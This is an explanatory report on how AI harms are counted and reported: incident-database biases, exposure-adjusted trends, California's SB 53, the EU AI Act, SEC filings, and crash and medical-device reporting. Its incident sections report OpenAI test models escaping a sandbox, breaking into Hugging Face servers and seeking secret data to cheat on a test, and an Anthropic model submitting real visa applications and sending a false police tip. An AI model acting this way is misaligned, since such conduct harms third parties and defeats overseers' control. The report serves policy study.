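| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that a harm is counted | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
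| Recorded harms | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Each use is 40 percent less likely to cause harm in the second year, but people use the system so much more that there are still 500 more harms. A newspaper that reported a tripling of harm would be badly wrong, and so would a company that attributed the whole rise in recorded harms to publicity. The recorded figures, 20 and 60, would be the same if use and reporting had stayed constant and each use had become three times as dangerous.

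In the United States, companies must report certain self-driving car crashes to the federal regulator. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation from industry figures, but the crash rate would still have fallen unless the true mileage was below about 108 million, little more than half the estimate.

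Most AI systems have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. The OECD instead shows incidents as a share of all AI news, and notes that this share has fallen. But news coverage is a poor measure of use. A surge in stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if AI systems were no safer.

### Why a developer that searches harder looks worse

A developer can raise its count by improving its detection. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 harmful conversations in a year. The first reads only its customers' complaints and learns of 10. The second searches its records and finds 400. If both publish their figures, the second looks 40 times as dangerous. Suppose the second company then halves its harmful conversations to 500 and improves its search to find 90 percent of them. It will publish 450, and its record will appear to have worsened.

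OpenAI's own disclosure also led to an entry in the AI Incident Database. In October 2025, the company published an estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week show signs of suicidal planning, and the entry is based on its figures. Google had published no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, so it had no such entry.

In September 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus published *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), citing an Axios report about OpenAI and Anthropic. He noted that most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm in the real world. Days earlier, the public had heard of "dozens" at OpenAI. The number of incidents involving AI agents can hardly have grown a thousandfold in days, so the rise was mainly in how many the public knew about. Tens of thousands of incidents may still be alarming, but the jump is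 weak evidence that agents were becoming more dangerous.

If readers punish the company that reports the most incidents, companies will have a reason to stop looking for them. A fairer comparison would require each company to publish how many conversations it searched and what share of the harmful ones its search can find.

### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging trends despite these problems. It starts with a precise monitoring question, which names the people or things at risk, what exposes them, the harm to count and the period. Their main example concerns conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

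The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available. They rank evidence in four tiers:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source;
2. an estimate that combines several partial sources;
3. a range from experts;
4. no estimate, if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

Incident databases can provide a minimum count of harms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The 2024 entries were both individual suicides. The 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were broader stories. Two of the broader stories, one based on OpenAI's figures and the other on a study of harmful chatbot personas, account for nearly all of the increase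 in harms.

To avoid inferring a trend from too few cases, the search program is supposed to report no trend if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues still mention that the database figures point in the same direction as their main estimate, but by their own rule these figures shouldn't count as support.

The paper's main estimate relies on partial sources. From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, the paper estimates that US chatbot users grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying OpenAI's 0.15 percent to all of them gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, the paper estimates that replies were poor 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.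 The result was about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by about 44 percent. The last step is to classify the pair of trends:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

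Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "unclassifiable" if it is too flat or too uncertain. To allow for errors, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulated many combinations. They gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent. The estimated number of harmful conversations still rose by 1.6 million, so "mitigating" here does not mean that there were fewer of them.

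The result also depends on less evidence than the calculation suggests. The harm figure is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of poor replies, so dividing it by the number of conversations leaves only the share of poor replies. That share fell from 60 percent in 2024 to an average of 33 percent in 2025. The data on users and web traffic affect that fall only by giving more weight to the busier months late in 2025. The simulation doesn't account for this because it treats errors in the harm figure and in the number of conversations as independent.

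The remaining evidence is OpenAI's testing of its own models on conversations it describes as challenging. Poor replies are probably rarer in ordinary conversations, so 2.4 million and 4 million may both be far too high. The downward trend is more reliable. Even if other companies' chatbots also gave poor replies 60 percent of the time in 2024, made no progress, and had 40 percent of the conversations in 2025, the overall share of poor replies would have fallen to about 44 percent. The trend would be wrong if OpenAI's tests overstated the improvement in real use, for instance in the very long conversations that preceded some of the suicides.

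Mengesha and colleagues also applied the method to four other questions. It gave an answer for self-driving cars, but they abstained on the other three:

- **AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Recorded data breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects a change in which organisations contributed data.
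- **Wrongful arrests after a false face-recognition match.** There are a few documented cases a year, and nobody keeps a full count of the searches by state and local police.
- **Investment scams that use deepfakes.** Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but most fraud victims never complain to the authorities, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached.

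In the two cases where the method gave an answer, companies supplied the decisive data, either voluntarily or because the law required it. News-based databases did not settle any of the five questions.

### Is the reporting bias stable?

Mengesha and colleagues rely on trends because a stable reporting bias cancels out. Their self-harm example offers a way to test whether the bias was stable. Here are the growth rates from the different sources they used:

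| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, harms represented | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000–55,000 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| OECD monitor, individual harms without duplicates | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

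The measures don't all count the same thing, and with numbers as small as 1 and 4, chance could explain much of the difference. The two databases also probably share many of their news sources, so their agreement on an increase is weaker evidence than it looks. But the change in the top row can't reflect a real change in harm, because it comes mostly from organisations publishing large estimates in 2025 that had no counterpart in 2024. The assumption of a stable bias rules out such changes in disclosure.

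Even the individual cases are hard to interpret. Reported cases tripled, as did the estimated number of conversations, so if the share of cases that get reported had stayed the same, harm per conversation would have stayed level. But the lawsuits of 2025 made chatbots and suicide a major news story, which gave families and reporters more reason to look for a chat history. If that doubled the chance of a case being reported, actual cases rose only by half, and harm per conversation fell by half. With only six cases and a guess about how reporting changed, we can't tell whether harm per conversation fell or stayed level.

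The databases also keep adding incidents after the year ends. Mengesha and colleagues' program allows three months for late reports, while the AI Incident Database sometimes adds cases after four years. Incidents from 2024 have had a year longer to be added than those from 2025, so comparing the two counts now could understate growth. An editor's search through one year's stories could raise or lower the apparent growth, depending on which year was searched. Analysts could reduce the problem by using the same news outlets and search terms for both years and counting only incidents added within the same time after the event. They would still have to check whether those outlets had become more interested in AI.

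## When a company knows of an AI harm, must it tell anyone?

A company usually doesn't have to tell anyone. It may know of AI harms that no journalist has heard about, but neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring it to report them. Cars and medical devices have their own reporting rules. In other sectors, reporting duties cover only certain AI systems and mostly serious harms, and the reports go to officials who generally don't publish them.

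### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to speak

The legal risk that McGregor described is one reason for companies to keep quiet. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details could help other developers avoid the same failure, but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case.

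A company that reports many incidents also looks worse than one that never looked for them. Some details may be confidential, such as users' conversations or an unfixed security hole. And a company that wanted to report might have had no obvious place to do so. As late as December 2025, the United States had no central database for AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

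On the other hand, the harm may become public anyway, and a company that hid it will then look worse in court and in the press. Developers also gain from hearing about each other's failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It was unclear how much they actually shared.

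### What the laws require

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

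- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

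A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would normally meet neither requirement, because only one person died and the developer had not lost control of the chatbot in the usual sense.

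California's public-records law doesn't cover the reports. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Members of the public can also submit reports confidentially, through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

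*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) objects that the law identifies risky models by the resources used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that what an AI agent can do depends more on its autonomy, tools and where people deploy it.

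The EU's AI Act has two separate duties, both of which concern a "serious incident". This is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

That is much broader than California's definition. A single death can be enough, and so can a violation of rights that injures nobody.

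Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and most other large developers have signed, adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

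Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. If software like Michigan's falsely accused thousands of Europeans of fraud, its provider would probably have to report it. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, but it applies only to those systems, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

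| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Nothing automatically |
| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread violations or disrupted infrastructure | Nothing automatically |
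| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A new state office | 72 hours | Yearly reports from the office |

In October 2026, the US government made a broader demand when the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill out failed to load. Days after making this demand, the task force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way for developers to disclose incidents, Hoefer writes.

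Three federal agencies also published guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if this affects no one outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit this definition. But the guidance is voluntary, and the task force's demand is not a law passed by Congress, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

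### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security test on some of its models. It had reduced their guardrails because they were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment. The models reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test (quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*).

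Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, describing more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to KQED, OpenAI disclosed days later that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. There were no known injuries and no sign of a billion dollars in damage, so the only clause that might have applied was the one about a model that deceives its developer.

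That clause is harder to judge. Cheating on OpenAI's test could count as deceiving OpenAI. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit the deception, and a security test isn't obviously one of them. But the state would also have to conclude that the models used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow's reading is defensible, though a cautious developer could have reported the breach anyway.

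OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. Article 55 may have required this if the breach did serious harm to property, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI had a duty to make it. It also didn't guarantee that anyone else would learn from the incident, since GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely. New York's law was not yet in force, and the White House made its demand three months later.

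The public therefore found out because the victim noticed the attack and chose to disclose it. If the victim had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, OpenAI might still have told the public, but no US rule clearly required it to. OpenAI later let outside investigators examine the incident. They agreed not to look into whether OpenAI had acted appropriately on what it knew and when, so their work can't establish how promptly it disclosed the breach.

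In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and soon subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, arguing that OpenAI's poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

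Hugging Face had already published its account, so silence might only have delayed the lawsuit and given Bonta something else to sue over. Another company could still take the lawsuit as a warning against disclosure.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Two studies from 2026 checked whether AI incidents appear in these companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

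In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) linked 307 of 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's main filings for the 12 months after the incident. The filings described only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3 percent) in enough detail to identify them. For 3 more, the filings mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without describing the incident. For another 278, the filings gave only generic warnings, and just 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the kind of harm involved.

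The few incidents that companies did disclose had mostly cost them money or led to formal legal action. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving unit, Cruise. To check whether their search had missed any disclosures, the researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure, and found none.

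Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used a more lenient test in *Whose Risks Count?* They checked whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk involved in each of 1,901 incidents, either before the incident or in the next filing. In half the cases (950), the company had not. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7 percent.

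Warnings have become more common. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never warned investors about fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But a company can warn that chatbots might give false information without telling investors that one already has.

These low figures are not evidence that the companies broke the law. One misleading answer from a chatbot hardly matters to an investor in Alphabet, even if it matters a great deal to the person misled. The 1.3 percent figure also shouldn't be used in the reporting chain as the chance that a known harm gets disclosed, because every incident in both studies had already reached a public database, usually through the press, and the researchers looked for it in only one kind of document. The studies show that securities filings add very little to the public record, but they can't measure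 how many harms companies know about and have never mentioned anywhere. Both samples also leave out privately held companies such as OpenAI.

Better filing rules could still do some good. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes including AI risks in existing filings and cites an SEC rule requiring companies to report material cyberattacks within four days. A similar rule for AI would speed up reports of harms that are costly to the company, but it would miss most others if it covered only material harms.

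### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such a rule would have removed most of the doubt about whether California should have received a report on the Hugging Face breach. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.

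It also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. Otherwise, a developer that deletes its logs after a month could report an incident on time and still leave investigators with no logs to examine. Airlines already have to keep the wreckage and flight recorders after a crash. The closest rule in the AI Act is in Article 73, which requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

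It is harder to decide whether a report should expose the company to punishment. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They distinguish between systems meant to help people learn from failures and systems meant to hold companies accountable. Few systems do both well, because people are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that can fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

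A safe harbour protects a company from some of the legal consequences of reporting. Fines alone may not be enough to make companies report. Suppose a harm would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits if it became public, and there is a 10 percent chance of that if the company says nothing. If the company would then also have to pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, silence costs it an average of $5.1 million (10 percent of $51 million). Reporting costs less only if the chance of the harm becoming public after a report is below 10.2 percent. If the company thinks reporting would raise the chance to even 11 percent, it would do better to keep quiet. If courts doubled the damages for concealment, the limit would rise to 20.2 percent.

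A safe harbour would instead reduce what the company loses by reporting, but it could also deprive the people harmed of evidence. Lawmakers could limit this risk by keeping the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to plaintiffs. They could also exclude reckless conduct from the protection, as airlines' reporting schemes exclude gross negligence. GovAI proposes a pilot, which seems sensible given how little evidence there is from AI companies.

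Wider duties would also produce many reports of little value. OpenAI and Anthropic alone are said to have found tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most with no known harm. If a regulator received 30,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about 17 full-time reviewers before it investigated anything. The FAA had the same trouble when its software generated far more alerts than 16 people could review. Regulators could ask for individual reports of serious incidents and only counts of minor ones, but someone at the company would then decide which were minor, and managers at Dallas/Fort Worth misused that kind of discretion.

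More people could report as well. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, with at least ten other reporting systems supplementing the main one. AI incidents may need several sources even more, because when someone runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computer, its developer can't see what happens. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain. AI reporting probably can't reach 91 percent, though, because a bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass, while an AI harm may leave no physical evidence.

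None of these duties can make a company report a harm it hasn't noticed. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, while it was searching its own records, and the police heard about it in early October. Even if SB 53 had required Anthropic to report the tip, the company could have met the deadline despite taking about two months to detect it.

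A reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for harms, because it must report whatever it finds. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. The law doesn't set a minimum for how thoroughly they must search.

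## Does mandatory reporting catch AI failures in cars and medical devices?

Cars and medical devices are the AI uses most like aviation, because the harm is often physical and the law requires companies to report much of it. Many cases probably still go uncounted. Often only a car's own data can show whether software was driving when it crashed, and when a medical device misses a disease, there may be no visible sign of the error.

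### What carmakers must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order. The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

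The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. The company has five days from learning of such a crash to report it if any of these happened:

- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user;
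- an airbag went off;
- a vehicle needed towing (for automated driving systems only).

Companies must also send monthly reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems. A crash must be included if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if the automated vehicle hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved.

An allegation in a lawsuit or news story is enough to start the time limit for reporting, so a company can't avoid reporting by declining to confirm what happened. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

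The 2025 amendment narrowed the order. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing, or minor damage when another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations, and declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies.

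The narrower reporting rule is a reasonable way to look for defects, but it makes counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. Mengesha and colleagues used the reports to calculate that self-driving crashes per mile fell between 2024 and 2025, though part of that fall may come from the rule change.

### How a carmaker learns that its software was driving

Police at a crash can't tell from the wreckage whether Autopilot was on. The driver may be dead, or may have reasons to blame the car or to hide that Autopilot was on. The best evidence is usually in the car's records, some of which it sends to the manufacturer over the mobile network as data called telemetry.

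NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which sets out the findings of its Autopilot investigation, describes large gaps in Tesla's telemetry. Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a mobile connection and the crash hasn't damaged the antenna. Even then, it mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt pretensioner. Airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021.

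The 18 percent figure suggests that telemetry misses many milder crashes, and NHTSA found that Tesla was unaware of some severe ones too. But the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla detects could be higher or lower than 18 percent, because the figure covers all makes of car, and Autopilot crashes may set off airbags more or less often than other crashes do. Tesla can also learn of a crash from a customer or a lawsuit. NHTSA concluded that the true crash rate with Autopilot on was uncertain.

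Most of the companies that NHTSA questioned had even less information than Tesla, because they relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes. Tesla files roughly 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Its drivers probably use such systems for more miles than competitors' drivers do, and its telemetry finds crashes that a competitor would never hear about. NHTSA thought telemetry did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and its competitors, and it based its findings on individual crashes as well as counts.

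Investigators at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They excluded 131 as indeterminate, 165 as the fault of another vehicle, and 81 because Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal.

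For 109 of those frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. In 59 of them, the driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. A fault like this is hard to find in a single crash, because the software may have worked as designed and the driver was supposed to be watching.

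In another 55 crashes, the driver seemed to have turned off the automatic steering by accident while the car continued to control its speed. Most of these cars crashed within five seconds, but 12 apparently took longer. A rule that counted only crashes with automatic steering on at impact would have missed all 55.

The length of the window also matters for Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to a June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's own safety statistics count a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of the crash. If a driver took over from FSD ten seconds before a sufficiently serious crash, Tesla would have to report it to NHTSA but could leave it out of its own FSD figures.

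### Late reports and missing details

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla was generally required to report within one or five days of receiving notice of a crash. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it.

NHTSA's follow-up letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists 123 reports. For some, Tesla gave its source as an "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that it found the crashes by searching data it already had. NHTSA also asks about crashes that customers told Tesla about but that the company may never have reported. If Tesla knew that these crashes met the reporting criteria, failing to report them would be underreporting in the strict sense.

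Reporting delays matter because regulators look for patterns. Electrek describes a crash involving FSD that Tesla took seven months to report. If several cars crashed in the same way after a software update, a delay that long could leave cars with the fault on the road for months before anyone at NHTSA saw the connection.

During a separate NHTSA investigation of FSD in poor visibility, Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. Here, crashes may have been missed earlier in the reporting process, because Tesla could have had data on a crash without recognising that FSD was involved.

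The public learns much less than the regulator. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for. According to Lambert, Tesla redacts all three in nearly every report, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. The public record of Tesla crashes therefore has low completeness, meaning that the recorded events lack much of the needed information.

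Lambert has been matching the redacted reports to fatal crashes in the local news, using unredacted details such as the city, month, model and time. The news stories had treated these crashes as ordinary accidents. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further matches in November. An incident database that relies on the press would probably have missed all of these crashes, even though the government had a report on each. A match shows that the system was active shortly before the crash, but not that it caused the crash.

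### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

A robotaxi company is more like an airline. It operates the cars itself, knows where each one should be, and has recordings from their sensors. Its crash count is therefore probably much more complete than the count for human drivers, who often exchange phone numbers after a minor collision and never call the police. Comparing the two raw counts would make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are.

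The usual correction for unreported crashes comes from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a 2023 report for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues. Its estimates draw on police reports, insurance data and a national telephone survey. According to Waymo, the robotaxi company, the report found that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. If so, dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true rate.

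By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77 with the correction and about 2.56 without it (3.77 × 0.68).

| Human benchmark | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate | Difference | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
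| Police-reported crashes only | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% lower | About 510 |
| Corrected for unreported crashes | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower | 841 |

Waymo does far better than human drivers with or without the correction, but the correction accounts for about 330 of the 841 crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. It matters more in Los Angeles, where the difference between Waymo and human drivers is smaller. Waymo's crash rate there is 65 percent lower than that of human drivers with the correction and about 49 percent lower without it. The correction could determine whether a less capable robotaxi looks safer than human drivers, since a company with 3 injury crashes per million miles would look 17 percent worse without it and 20 percent better with it.

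The 32 percent is also a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location. For crashes that only damage property, one part of Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60 percent and another gives it as 69.7 percent. Adjusting for the first figure would multiply the recorded human rate by 2.5, and adjusting for the second would multiply it by 3.3, which makes the benchmark about a third higher.

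Two of Waymo's other comparisons don't use the correction. Its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. If police miss some of the human crashes in these categories, the true differences are larger. A study of insurance claims, which didn't rely on police reports, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo took part in much of this research, but its crash data are public. Together, the results are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same areas.

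Analysts can also go wrong by counting crashes for human drivers but vehicles for robotaxis. An average crash in US police records involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they were.

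Researchers can check few other companies' systems this way, because the Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system that it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This method can include every company that files reports, but it can't show which cars crash more often.

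### How reports reach the medical device database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again.

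Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. They don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. As with cars, the reporting period starts when the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of the event.

The US General Accounting Office estimated in *Medical Devices: Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986) that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made hospital reporting compulsory in 1990, so that estimate can't be applied to today's system. The FDA warns that its MAUDE database can't show how often a problem occurs, partly because nobody knows how often each device is used.

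### What the reports show about AI devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, looked for reports on AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports for a set of 823 devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent of the reports, leaving fewer than 20 for all the others.

The products with the most reports included a home blood glucose meter and a system that identifies bacteria. Users can check the results of both against another test, which may be one reason their errors were found. The hundreds of devices with no reports may be safe, hardly used, or wrong in ways that nobody notices, and MAUDE data can't show which.

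Even when a report exists, it often doesn't show whether the AI was at fault. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. They judged 108 (25 percent) potentially related to the AI, while another 148 (34 percent) contained too little information to tell. The true share could therefore be as high as 60 percent, or below 25 percent if some of the 108 had other causes.

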